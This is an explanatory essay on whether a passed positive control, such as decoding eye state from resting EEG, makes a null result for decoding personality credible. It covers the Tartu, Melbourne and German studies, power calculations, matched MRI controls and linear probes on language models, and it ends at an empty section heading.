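# Positive controls for null probe results: does a failure to decode a trait show that the trait is absent?

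## Why a failed attempt to decode a trait has more than one explanation

Decoding means predicting a label from recorded brain activity, or from the numbers a neural network computes internally, and scoring the predictions on data not used in training. Neuroscientists use it to find out what information a brain signal carries, and AI researchers use it in the same way on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Suppose a researcher records the brain activity of about 300 people and trains a classifier (a program that assigns examples to classes) to tell the more extraverted half from the less extraverted half. On new people, the classifier is right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Extraversion may leave no trace in the recordings, but the score could be the same if it does leave one and the researcher mixed up two files, chose the wrong kind of classifier or needed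 ten times as many people.

Researchers often check a failed decoding attempt by running the same analysis on something that is certainly in the data. In *Personality cannot be predicted from the power of resting state EEG*, Korjus, Uusberg and colleagues (2015) tested whether their methods could at least tell open eyes from closed ones. How much such a check proves depends on how decoding works and how it can fail.

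### Decoding from a scalp and from a language model

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Korjus and colleagues used 32 electrodes to record people sitting at rest, then converted each recording into a power spectrum, which gives the strength of the signal at each frequency. They used these strengths as the classifier's input features. To label the data, they gave participants a personality questionnaire and split the sample at the median for each trait into a "high" and a "low" half.

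With a language model, the features are activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. The model breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave every character a score on each trait, and the explanations served as a self-description. The researchers then prompted the model to respond in keeping with a description, asked it an ordinary question, and collected the activations at every layer. Their labels therefore describe a persona, a character that a prompt tells the model to play, and not the model's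 own default tendencies.

The remaining steps are much the same in both procedures. Training adjusts the classifier until its predictions fit the labels on one part of the data. With thousands of features and only a few hundred examples, the classifier can nearly always find a fit, even if only by chance. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem, called overfitting, as learning noise peculiar to the training data. Researchers therefore judge the classifier by its score on examples held out from training.

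Cross-validation is the usual way to get such a score without wasting data. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the examples into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, repeats this until every part has been tested once, and averages the results. Korjus and colleagues placed a second round of cross-validation inside the first because they were trying 648 combinations of settings for each trait. If they had chosen the best combination using the same people they used for the final score, luck alone would have inflated that score. Work on language models also uses cross-validation. For example, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) used five folds on sets of 400 and 600 online posts.

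Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the simplest score, but it depends on the mix of classes. If nine examples in ten are "low", a classifier that always answers "low" is 90% accurate and useless. A median split avoids this by making the two classes equal in size. Accuracy also depends on where the classifier sets the cut-off between the two answers, so many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, define it as the likelihood that a classifier gives a higher score to an example that has the property than to one that lacks it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. After a median split, a classifier that ranks everyone correctly but sets its cut-off so low that it calls everybody an extravert has an accuracy of 50% and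 an AUROC of 1.0.

Random guessing produces a range of scores around 50%. With 289 people, the size of the EEG sample, guesses would be right between roughly 44% and 56% of the time in 95 attempts out of 100. A score inside that range is a null result, and the 51% from this sample is well inside it. Smaller samples make the range considerably wider. In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, another EEG study, a classifier had to score above 60.11% on one task and 63.59% on another to count as better than chance.

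### What a linear probe computes

Most attempts to read a property from a language model use a linear probe, a classifier that works from a weighted sum of activations:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one place in the model, w₁ to wₙ are weights learned in training, and b is a constant. If the label is a trait score, as in Frising and Balcells, s is the predicted score. If the label is yes or no, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts s into a probability, and the prediction is "yes" when s is above zero. Brain decoding often uses the same arithmetic, with a weight for each sensor at each moment instead of each activation.

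The term "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They take readings without changing the network. They measure only linear separability, which is whether a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) divides the classes. If extraversion showed up only as two activations being both high or both low, no weighted sum of the two could detect it.

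One of Alain and Bengio's experiments shows that a probe can fail on information that is certainly present. They probed ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, for the kind of object in a photograph. The probe was wrong 31% of the time at the last layers and 99% of the time on the input picture, even though everything the later layers contain about the object comes from that picture. To keep the probes small, they had pooled each channel of a layer into a single number, which reduced a colour photograph to three numbers. Anyone can look at the photograph and see that the object is there despite the 99% error rate, but a personality trait can't be checked that way.

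### Traits, states and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency that differs between individuals, whereas a state is a passing condition, such as being drowsy or having one's eyes shut. The Big Five, the most widely used scheme for human traits, has five dimensions: neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Some questionnaires reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. People vary by degree on each dimension, so grouping them into "high" and "low" extraverts is a convenience of the analysis.

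A researcher who wants to decode a state can collect many examples of it from one volunteer in an afternoon, but each volunteer supplies only one example of a trait, however long the recording.

A trait is harder to define for a language model. The nearest equivalent is a tendency that persists across many prompts and distinguishes one model from another. An assigned persona is closer to a state, because it lasts only as long as its prompt. The subject matter of a text is even further from a trait. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) used linear probes to identify which of the Big Five a questionnaire item was about, but this result doesn't show whether the model that processed the item is itself agreeable or neurotic.

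### Positive and negative controls

The Covid-19 swab test shows how medical laboratories deal with doubtful negatives. The instructions for the version from the CDC (2023), the American public health agency, require several controls. One tube contains water instead of a sample and must stay negative. If it doesn't, the run is contaminated. This tube is a negative control, a target known to be absent or meaningless, which is used to show that the analysis does not find what is not there. Another tube contains synthetic viral RNA and must come out positive. This is a positive control, a target known to be present, which is used to show that the analysis can find something.

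The laboratory also looks for a human gene in each patient's own specimen. If neither the virus nor the human gene turns up, the laboratory must report the result as "invalid" rather than "not detected", because the swab may have missed the patient's cells or the chemistry may have failed. Even when every control works, the CDC warns that a negative does not rule out infection. In one series of trials with known amounts of viral RNA, the test detected one of its two viral markers in 19 of 20 samples at one copy per microlitre, but in only 13 of 20 at about a third of that concentration. The synthetic RNA in the control tube can therefore be detected correctly while the test misses the virus in a patient who has very little of it.

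In decoding, shuffled labels serve the same purpose as the water. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a version in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that does well on both is probably memorising. Negative controls like this guard against false success, while positive controls guard against false failure. The eyes-open check most resembles the human gene, because the researchers look in the same kind of recording for something else that should be there.

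### Six ways to score 51%

Early work on probing often took failure at face value. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Recent authors are more careful. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), allows that the probe may simply not be expressive enough, and *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen test questions in training, treats a negative probe result as weak evidence of absence. There are more possibilities than these:

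1. The pipeline, the whole chain from raw recording to score, is broken. A script may have paired the labels with the wrong people, or a cleaning step may have removed the signal along with the noise.
2. The study has too little statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists.
3. The trait does not vary in the data. If every activation comes from one model with one set of default tendencies, there is no "high" group to separate from a "low" one. A disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, may also be silent because those conditions never arose.
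4. The labels are unsound. A questionnaire may measure something other than the trait, such as how respondents like to present themselves, and the doubt grows when the respondent is a language model.
5. The information is there in a form the classifier cannot read. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, cite a study of macaque monkeys in which brain scans gave no usable information about whose face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons in the same areas showed a strong response to identity.
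6. The trait really is absent from what the researcher recorded. For EEG even this is a modest claim, since the electrodes pick up only part of the brain's activity and extraverts exist whatever the electrodes pick up.

Several of these can hold at once. A small study with poor labels may also have a bug in it.

Views differ on how many of the six explanations a passed positive control rules out. On the most favourable view, it rules out enough to make the null credible, because if the method works on a known target and fails on the trait, the most likely explanation is that the trait is absent. Korjus and colleagues lean towards this view in their title, though their discussion concedes that the null may be a false negative. On a stricter view, the control rules out only a faulty pipeline, and the other explanations remain possible. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a general asymmetry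 between detection and absence, in which a failed detection limits only what one instrument could find in one population.

It is still disputed whether a positive control borrowed from brain research works as well for a language model, and there is little direct evidence. Published personality probes of language models mostly report success, on assigned personas, and no published null result for a trait appears to have come with a positive control. Sion ran a similar experiment in small symbolic worlds, testing whether a probe could identify from a model's activations which of two untaken routes continued. The positive controls passed, but the probe scored 0.521 where chance was 0.5, a difference that luck could easily produce (p = 0.18). Sion did not conclude that the model had no representation of the other routes.

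## The view that a passed control makes the null credible: eyes open versus eyes closed

The study by Korjus and colleagues is the most favourable case for the view that a passed control makes a null credible. They tried to decode both personality and eye state from the same people's recordings, with nearly the same procedure, and succeeded only with eye state. Other groups have since repeated the search for personality, one of them with 772 people, and their results provide some evidence on whether the null was credible.

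### Searching 289 recordings for personality

The recordings came from twelve experiments at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Before the tasks began, participants sat alone in a dim, quiet room and relaxed for one to three minutes with their eyes open, looking at a black cross on a screen, and for the same length of time with their eyes closed. They had already filled in a 240-item online questionnaire, which gave them scores on the Big Five traits and on two narrower aspects of each trait, such as compassion and politeness for agreeableness.

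The classifier was a support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes where the gap between them is widest. Korjus and colleagues did not know in advance which features of a spectrum might reflect personality, so they tried many. They used the eyes-open or the eyes-closed spectrum, and kept the 32 electrodes separate or pooled them into seven regions. They also tried three ways of grouping the frequencies, three ways of normalising the numbers, three degrees of compression, two penalties for training errors and three kinds of boundary, one flat and two curved. These options combine into 648 settings (2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3), and the inner round of cross-validation chose the best one for each trait. Because some boundaries were curved, the search covered patterns that a linear probe would miss.

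Extraversion did somewhat better than the 51% in the opening example. Tested individually, extraversion and openness both beat chance at the usual 5% level, which takes about 55% correct in a sample of this size. But five independent tests at that level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵), and fifteen have a better than even chance. The researchers therefore applied two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and the false discovery rate correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Neither trait remained significant under either correction. Among the ten aspects, only the narrower form of openness beat chance before correction, and it did not remain significant afterward.

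A median split discards information, because it treats somebody just above the middle the same as the most extraverted person. The team therefore tried to predict the full scores as well, using two kinds of regression that drop unhelpful features. Neither predicted any trait significantly better than using the sample average for everybody (all p > 0.4). The team then rescored all the participants relative to people of their own age and sex, in case age and sex differences were hiding the personality differences, and ran the classifier again. Accuracy was now well short of significance for every trait, including extraversion and openness (all p > 0.1).

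### The same search for eye state

For the control, Korjus and colleagues kept only the eyes-open recording from half of the participants and only the eyes-closed recording from the other half, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart. This left 289 examples with one label each, as there are for a trait. It was a harder test than comparing each person's two recordings directly, because the classifier had to detect eye state despite all the other differences between people's spectra, just as it would have to detect extraversion.

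The choice between eyes-open and eyes-closed spectra no longer applied, which halved the number of settings to 324. The classifier was right for 248 of the 289 participants (85.8%). Guessing would get about 145 right, and seldom more than 161.

Eye state is easy to read because of the alpha rhythm, an oscillation of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) that is strongest towards the back of the head and grows when people close their eyes. In *The two decades brainclinics research archive for insights in neurophysiology (TDBRAIN) database*, a large collection of EEG recordings, closing the eyes raised power in this range by 0.89 standard deviations at one electrode, a large effect by the standards of psychology. *EEG Data Quality*, a study of people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder at several centres, used the same change to check that its recordings were sound. Average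 alpha activity at that electrode rose from 0.25 to 0.68 (standard deviations 0.26 and 0.75), but people varied so much that some must have had less alpha with their eyes closed than others had with their eyes open. This overlap may account for some of the 41 people the Tartu classifier got wrong.

The control rules out any fault serious enough to have ruined both analyses. If the electrodes had recorded mostly noise, if the cleaning had removed the brain's rhythms along with the blinks, or if the program that computed the spectra had a serious bug, the score for eye state would also have been close to 50%. A mistake in the cross-validation, or a search that tended to settle on poor settings, would have had the same effect. The result also shows that 289 people are enough to train a classifier on so many features when the signal is strong, which answers a common worry about small samples.

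The control would not have revealed a mix-up in the questionnaire scores, because the labels for eye state came from the recording session. If a script had given every participant somebody else's extraversion score, the control would still have reached 85.8%.

In a 2014 preprint of the study, Korjus and colleagues included a second control, using the same procedure to classify 309 participants, 209 of them women, by sex. The classifier was wrong 22% of the time, whereas always answering "female" would have been wrong 32.4% of the time. Sex is more like a trait than eye state is, because it is a lasting difference between people, but the journal version left this control out.

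The preprint also supports the null. Its sample was slightly different and its cleaning rules were looser. For example, it rejected stretches of recording when the voltage swung by more than 200 microvolts, and the journal version halved that limit. In the preprint, none of the five main traits beat chance, and politeness was the only aspect that did so before correction. In the journal version, politeness no longer beat chance before correction, but extraversion and openness did. A real signal should survive a change in cleaning, so these uncorrected results look like luck.

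### What the authors concluded

The favourable view fits these results well. The two analyses differed mainly in their labels, and the null result remained when the researchers changed the analysis, so the most likely explanation is that the spectra contain little information about personality.

Korjus and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from the control, that the failure was probably not due to "systematic algorithmic or implementation mistakes". In the abstract they described reading personality from these spectra as "extremely noisy, if possible at all", which is much weaker than the "cannot be predicted" of their title.

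They also listed several reasons the null could be a false negative. Their sample was large for an EEG study but small for machine learning, and more data might have produced significant results. A power spectrum leaves out the phase of each rhythm, which is the point a wave has reached in its cycle, so the analysis cannot show whether a wave peaks at the front of the head before or after it peaks at the back. Some evidence also suggests that personality has more to do with the brain's structure, or with deep regions that scalp electrodes are unlikely to pick up. Finally, a trait may show only in how the brain responds to particular situations, and few such situations arise while a person rests in a quiet room.

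Eye state would have been just as easy to decode even if all these reservations were correct. Later studies with more people or different features are therefore a better guide to whether the null was right than an even higher score on the control would have been.

### A positive result for agreeableness and its replication

Five years later, a Melbourne group reported success in *Decoding personality trait measures from resting EEG* (Jach, Feuerriegel and Smillie, 2020). They recorded 168 people at rest before a task, and 96 of them again afterwards, with eyes open and closed each time. They predicted each trait from one narrow frequency band at a time, in 1 Hz steps from 1 to 30 Hz, instead of giving the whole spectrum to one classifier. They decoded agreeableness from frequencies between 8 and 19 Hz in all four recording periods. They also decoded neuroticism from 3 to 6 Hz, though less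 consistently.

Five traits, thirty frequencies and four recording periods make 600 combinations, so some successes were likely to occur by chance. The agreement between the four periods makes chance a less likely explanation, but only somewhat, because the same people were recorded in all four. An accidental match between their spectra and their questionnaire answers could recur in every period.

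It is also unclear whether the signal, if real, reflected a trait. *How brain rhythms can reveal your personality* (2020), the three researchers' article for general readers, notes that agreeable people may simply have felt happy to be helping with research. The classifier would then have detected a passing mood that was more likely in agreeable people.

Fruehlinger, Paul and Wacker (2024) tested the result directly in a much larger study, *Can personality traits be predicted from resting-state EEG oscillations?* They applied the Melbourne method to 772 people, again with eyes open and closed, before and after unrelated tasks. They could not replicate the finding for agreeableness and found no meaningful result for any other trait. They concluded that traits "may at least not be substantially predictable" from resting spectral power.

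The word "substantially" reflects their criterion that a result was meaningful only if the predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.20 or more in every recording condition. At a correlation of 0.20, the predictions account for 4% of the variation in a trait, so this null does not rule out weaker effects.

Anyone who believed the Tartu null in 2015 because the eye-state control had passed would have been right to expect no strong signal from resting power, and would have had some reason to doubt the Melbourne result when it appeared. This is a reason to trust a null with a good control. But most of the evidence for the Tartu null now comes from the 772 new participants, and the eye-state control could not have provided that evidence.

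The German group later found something closer to a demanding control. Fruehlinger, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Sleepiness but neither fluid nor crystallized intelligence can be predicted*, used the same dataset and decoding procedure to look for intelligence and for how sleepy people said they felt. Neither reasoning ability nor general knowledge reached 0.20 in any condition in the full sample. Sleepiness did, at 2 Hz and at 15 to 18 Hz, in eyes-closed recordings made after the tasks. The sleepiness results agreed with earlier work, which the researchers took as a sign that the data were good and the method worked.

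Sleepiness leaves a much fainter trace than closing the eyes, so detecting it is better evidence that the method is sensitive. However, it reached 0.20 in only one of the four conditions, and only after the researchers had separated the rhythms from the rest of the signal. Sleepiness would also have been a null under the rule that a result must hold in every condition. The researchers suggest that people differed less in sleepiness before the tasks.

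### Separating rhythms from the background

The separation matters because a power spectrum mixes two things. Rhythms such as alpha appear as peaks, which make up the periodic part. The peaks sit on a smooth background, the aperiodic part, which falls as frequency rises. A common way to describe the power P at frequency f is:

log P(f) = b − χ log f + peaks

The offset b sets the overall height of the background, and the exponent χ sets how steeply it falls. Two people with identical alpha peaks can differ in total alpha power because their backgrounds differ, and a classifier trained on total power cannot easily separate the peak from the background.

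In *Disentangling periodic and aperiodic resting EEG correlates of personality*, Pacheco, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2024) separated the periodic part of the signal from the aperiodic background in recordings from 300 people. They decoded all five traits from the periodic part, with correlations of about 0.20, and also decoded agreeableness from total power and from the background. If these results are right, the Tartu team missed a weak signal partly because they had not removed the background. But the German replication made the same separation in its larger sample and found no meaningful link between either part and any of the five traits.

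The Melbourne group's second success came partly from the same people as its first. Bailey, Pacheco and Smillie (2025), in *Cortical travelling waves relate to variation in personality traits*, explain that the 300 participants included people from the earlier Melbourne study. The two positive results for agreeableness should therefore count for less than two results from separate samples.

Bailey and colleagues used these recordings to measure alpha waves that travel across the scalp, which a power spectrum does not capture. These waves appear as small differences in phase from one electrode to the next. To check that there were waves to measure, they first compared the recordings with copies in which they had shuffled the electrode positions. In every direction, the real waves were on average at least 18 times as strong as those in the shuffled copies. This confirmed that the measurement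 worked, but it could not show that the waves were related to personality.

More agreeable people had stronger waves travelling from the right side of the head to the left (a rank correlation of 0.263), and more open people had stronger waves travelling from front to back (0.197). Both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but those for the other three traits did not. The result for agreeableness also held after the researchers controlled for the strength of the alpha rhythm, so it does not simply repeat the earlier finding about power. It supports the Tartu team's warning that phase might hold extra information.

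The size of these correlations is less certain. The researchers searched many directions and frequencies for the strongest link, then measured the correlation there in the same people, which tends to exaggerate it. They repeated the test on ten random halves of the sample and found the correlation for agreeableness in all ten, but everyone in those halves had contributed to the original finding. A new sample is needed to show whether the waves predict personality in other people.

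Studies from 2026 have done little to resolve the disagreement. In *Resting‐State EEG Aperiodic Activity and Negative Affective Vulnerability*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 adults in Beijing with their eyes closed. People high in neuroticism had a steeper background, with a correlation of 0.338 across the whole scalp. The Melbourne group could consistently decode only agreeableness from the steepness of the background, and the German group found no meaningful link with any trait. Lin and colleagues call the relationship between background activity and personality "unstable" and suggest that differences in methods, samples and culture may be responsible. Their own correlation comes from one sample, and they did not test whether it could predict new people's scores.

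Postepski and Wojcik (2026), in *CNN-based classifier for subject-independent MBTI Extraversion/Introversion preference classification*, cite a meta-analysis of 79 samples and 5,700 people in which a long-studied difference between the left and right frontal areas at rest explained less than 0.4% of the variation in extraversion and neuroticism. They instead recorded 50 people who were doing memory tasks or listening to a relaxation recording, cut the raw signal into four-second segments, and trained three neural networks to tell extraverts from introverts, as classified by the Myers–Briggs questionnaire. The best network correctly classified about 65% of segments from people who were not in its training data. The study used about 6,100 segments, but these have only 50 people's labels between them. If each person's segments tend to be right or wrong together, guessing would score between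 about 36% and 64% in 95 attempts out of 100, so 65% is barely above the range expected from guessing.

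## The view that a passed control clears only the pipeline

On the stricter view, the Tartu control is weak because it was so easy. Closing the eyes changes the EEG so much that almost any working analysis will detect the change. A score of 85.8% therefore shows that the analysis runs, but it is poor evidence that the same analysis could have detected a trait with a much fainter trace.

### The weakest trait that 289 people could reveal

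Suppose a classifier gives each person a score, and these scores correlate with extraversion at some value r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution and the researcher splits each at its median, the classifier will be right this often:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula gives the probability that two correlated quantities fall on the same side of their medians. Accuracy is 50% when the correlation is 0 and 100% when it is 1, but it rises slowly at first. A correlation of 0.2, which Fruehlinger and colleagues call a typical effect size in personality psychology, gives an accuracy of only 56.4%. A trait would need a correlation of about 0.90 to match the 85.8% for eye state.

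Korjus and colleagues tested five traits, so the Bonferroni correction required each result to be significant at the 1% level. With 289 people, that means classifying at least 165 correctly, or 57.1%. The table gives the power to reach this threshold for several correlations and the number of people a study would need for 80% power, the usual target.

| Correlation r | Expected accuracy | Power with 289 people | People needed for 80% power |
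|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.2% | 10% | about 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 56.4% | 43% | about 620 |
| 0.3 | 59.7% | 83% | about 270 |
| 0.90 (equivalent of eye state) | 85.8% | over 99.9% | about 20 |

The study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting, is a correlation of about 0.29. The control would probably have passed with 20 people, so its success with 289 is no evidence that 289 were enough to decode a trait.

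These figures assume that the scores are normally distributed, that each person is an independent trial in a binomial test (the test used for coin flips), and that the classifier already has the best weights. The second assumption is slightly optimistic, because the training sets in cross-validation overlap and the predictions are therefore not fully independent. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* (Dubois, Galdi and colleagues, 2018) compared the standard formulas with the scores obtained after shuffling the labels 1,000 times, and found that chance produced a wider range of scores than the formulas predict.

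The assumption about the weights is much more generous. The Tartu classifier learned its weights from about 260 people at a time. That is enough for a pattern as strong as the alpha rhythm, but when the pattern is weak, much of what a classifier learns is noise, and it predicts new people less well than the best possible classifier would. *From maps to models* (2026), a study of how reliable small brain-imaging studies are, gives an idea of the loss. It reports that for most combinations of task and measuring instrument, predictive models had well under 80% power even with 100 participants. Predictions improved with sample size but were still below the study's benchmark with 10,000 people.

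However, the Tartu team's regressions used the full scores. A test on full scores needs about 1,000 people to detect a correlation of 0.1, compared with 2,500 after a median split. With ideal weights, such a test in 289 people would have had about 86% power to detect a correlation of 0.2 and 26% power to detect one of 0.1. The failed regressions therefore make a correlation of 0.2 less likely than the table alone suggests, but they do little to exclude 0.1.

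### How strong a link is plausible

Whether the low power matters depends on how strong the link between personality and brain measurements is likely to be. *From big associations to big practices* (2025), a paper on methods in personality neuroscience, concludes from large studies of brain structure that any true associations are "extremely small in magnitude". It plots the sample sizes needed to detect correlations between 0.02 and 0.05. By its method, detecting a correlation of 0.05 takes about 3,100 people and detecting one of 0.02 takes about 19,600, before correcting for testing several traits.

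Even estimates like these may be too low. Researchers often estimate power by drawing many small samples from one large dataset and counting how often an effect appears. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (2025) shows that this method is biased when the samples approach the size of the dataset, and that a well-known set of estimates was too optimistic by an order of magnitude.

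EEG traces of personality could be stronger than structural ones, but published successes are a poor guide to their strength, because small studies reach significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* (2026) found that comparisons with 30 people had only about 10% power on average. Of the features that did reach significance, 98.6% had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. A researcher who took the expected correlation from such studies would greatly overestimate the power of a new study.

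The German study of intelligence offers a better hint. Predictions of intelligence never reached the threshold of 0.20 in the full sample, but in an exploratory analysis Fruehlinger and colleagues found clusters of frequencies that predicted reasoning ability at about r = 0.10. The locations of these clusters varied between recording conditions. They concede that their threshold may have been too conservative. If personality leaves a trace of that size, the Tartu study had about a one in ten chance of finding it.

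### What the control adds to the evidence

Bayes' rule quantifies how much a passed control should change beliefs about the trait. It does this through the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of a null result if the trait is absent, divided by its probability if the trait is present. A ratio of 1 means the null result is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 10 would make it strong evidence of absence.

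Let b be the probability that the pipeline is broken and α the false-positive rate. A broken pipeline produces a null about as often as an absent trait does, so

likelihood ratio = (1 − α) / [(1 − b)(1 − power) + b(1 − α)]

Suppose a trait has r = 0.3 and a researcher, before seeing the control result, gives the pipeline a 20% chance of being broken. With the threshold at 165 correct answers, α is 0.009. A working pipeline misses the trait with probability 0.168, so the denominator is 0.8 × 0.168 + 0.2 × 0.991 = 0.333, and the ratio is about 3.0. If a broken pipeline would certainly fail the control, a pass reduces b to zero and raises the ratio to 0.991/0.168, or about 5.9. A researcher who started at even odds would then be 86% confident that no trait of that strength is present, compared with 75% without the control.

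With r = 0.1, the ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.10, and confidence in absence stays at about 52%. With r = 0.2, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.7, which is still weak evidence.

No control can raise the ratio above (1 − α)/(1 − power), which is its value when the pipeline is certain to work. A control scoring 99% instead of 85.8% would not change the evidence about a weak trait, but adding participants would strengthen it by increasing the power.

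The calculation also assumes that a pipeline either works or is completely broken, but many faults are partial. Suppose an error had replaced half of the recordings with noise. The pipeline would still have decoded eye state with about 68% accuracy, far above chance, but the expected accuracy for a trait with r = 0.3 would have dropped to 55%, and the power would have fallen from 83% to about 24%. A researcher who checked only whether the control was significant would have missed the fault. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the control's score with what other laboratories get from similar data, since 68% for eye state should look suspicious.

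Treating the result as null also loses information. Extraversion and openness beat chance before correction but not after it, so each had between 159 and 164 correct answers. Guessing gives a score in that range about 4% of the time, and a trait with r = 0.2 would do so about 27% of the time. Taken alone, each score therefore favours a weak trait over no trait by nearly seven to one. The failed regressions and the preprint, in which neither trait beat chance, are evidence against a weak trait, while the eye-state control is not evidence either way.

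### Controls that resemble a trait

The obvious remedy is a harder control, ideally a matched control that resembles the trait in effect size, in how it varies and in how the brain signal encodes it. Eye state fails on the first two counts because it is easy to decode and varies within a person from minute to minute. Three large MRI studies used targets that are harder to predict and, like a trait, differ between people.

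In *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome*, Rauland, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the Big Five personality traits from the brain's nerve-fibre connections, which they mapped using scans that track the movement of water. The scans and personality questionnaires came from 426 unrelated adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain images. Because there is no agreed way to turn such scans into predictions, they tried every combination of 19 ways of dividing up the brain, three measures of connection strength, three groups of participants and four ways of choosing features. Across the five traits, this made 3,420 pipelines.

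The correlation between predicted and actual trait scores averaged −0.003 across all results. Of about 123,000 results, 262 had a correlation above 0.2. Some of these came from picking the most successful brain region after seeing the test scores. When the researchers chose the region using only the training data, the advantage of single regions disappeared.

The control was to predict a combined score from seven tests of mental ability. When all the connections were used in the mixed-sex group, the average correlation was about 0.15 for mental ability and 0.02 for personality. The best single pipeline reached 0.28 for ability and 0.19 to 0.23 for each of the traits.

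This control is far closer to a trait than eye state is, because it gives one score per person, in the same people, and is hard to predict. Its success suggests that the method would also have detected a personality link of about 0.15. However, the sampling error of a correlation in 426 people is roughly 0.05, so a link of that size or smaller could easily average out to what Rauland and colleagues found. Running thousands of pipelines doesn't reduce this error, because they all used overlapping groups of the same people. The researchers take the comparison as confirmation of their methods, but suggest that unreliable personality scores and the limits of fibre mapping may also have kept the predictions low.

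In *Prediction of Verbal Abilities From Brain Connectivity Data Across the Lifespan*, Früh, Mendl‐Heinisch and colleagues (2025) got a null result for an ability instead of a personality trait. They tried to predict vocabulary and verbal fluency in 717 Germans aged 18 to 85 from fibre connections and from how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They measured success by R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. R² for verbal ability never exceeded 0.03 and was often negative, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average for everybody.

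The same method predicted age with an R² of up to 0.72 and classified sex correctly in up to 86.7% of people. Früh and colleagues noted that these scores match those of earlier studies, a comparison that would reveal a partial fault. They concluded that the method most likely did not cause the null result. But age and sex are easy to decode, and so are open to the same objection as eye state.

The more interesting comparison is with two nonverbal abilities, processing speed and visual working memory, for which R² reached 0.22. They seem like ideal controls because they are also scores on mental tests, but they correlated more strongly with age than verbal ability did. The correlation with age was −0.59 for processing speed and −0.58 for visual working memory, compared with −0.20 for the combined verbal score.

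A model that could decode only age from the brain would therefore still appear to predict processing speed. If it captured 72% of the variation in age, it would account for about 0.72 × 0.59², or 25%, of the variation in processing speed and about 0.72 × 0.20², or 3%, of the variation in verbal ability. The best results Früh and colleagues report are close to these figures. Two of their other results fit this explanation. When the sample was split into younger and older halves, which reduced the variation in age, R² for the nonverbal abilities never exceeded 0.07 in the younger half or 0.03 in the older half. Adding brain data to a model that already included age, sex and education did not improve its predictions. So the apparently close control may have mostly tested whether age could be decoded, as the age control already did.

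Dubois and colleagues came closest to a matched control. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, with an hour of resting recordings from each of 884 people in the Human Connectome Project. Before turning to personality, they tried to reproduce an earlier finding that such recordings predict fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In their final analysis, the predictions correlated at 0.26 with scores on a 24-item reasoning test, and none of 1,000 shuffled versions did as well.

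They then predicted openness with a correlation of 0.24. Their predictions of the other four traits did not differ significantly from chance. Because open people tend to score higher on reasoning tests, the researchers had first removed the part of each personality score that intelligence could account for. Otherwise they might have predicted openness only by decoding intelligence, which was their control. They also removed the effects of age, sex, head movement and several other influences, including a change in the scanner's image-processing software that happened to coincide with slightly higher openness scores.

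The reasoning test was a hard enough control to expose weak methods. Dubois and colleagues tried 36 combinations of recording session, processing and prediction model. Some of those that closely copied the earlier study predicted intelligence with correlations of only 0.03 and 0.04. An eye-state control would probably have passed with any of the combinations, even those that could barely detect a real difference between people.

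Openness is a useful control for the other four traits. It comes from the same questionnaire, so decoding it successfully makes it unlikely that a script paired the answers with the wrong people, a fault the Tartu control could not have revealed. This success also shows that the method can detect at least one personality trait at about 0.24. Neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness therefore probably have no link of that strength with these recordings. The case is weaker for extraversion, which showed positive correlations in many of the separate analyses, though not a significant one in the final analysis.

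The drawback of a close control is that a positive control must certainly be in the data, and this is harder to establish when the control is as faint as the target. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* (2024) compared the strongest correlation between fluid intelligence and any single connection in three datasets. It was 0.21 in 900 people from the Human Connectome Project, 0.12 in 3,928 people from a second project and 0.07 in 32,725 from a third. This shrinkage affects Dubois and colleagues' result less, because they combined many connections and tested their predictions on new families. But a smaller study that used intelligence as its control could fail to detect it even with a sound pipeline, and the researchers would then not know how to interpret their null result for personality.

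### A null with passing controls and too little data

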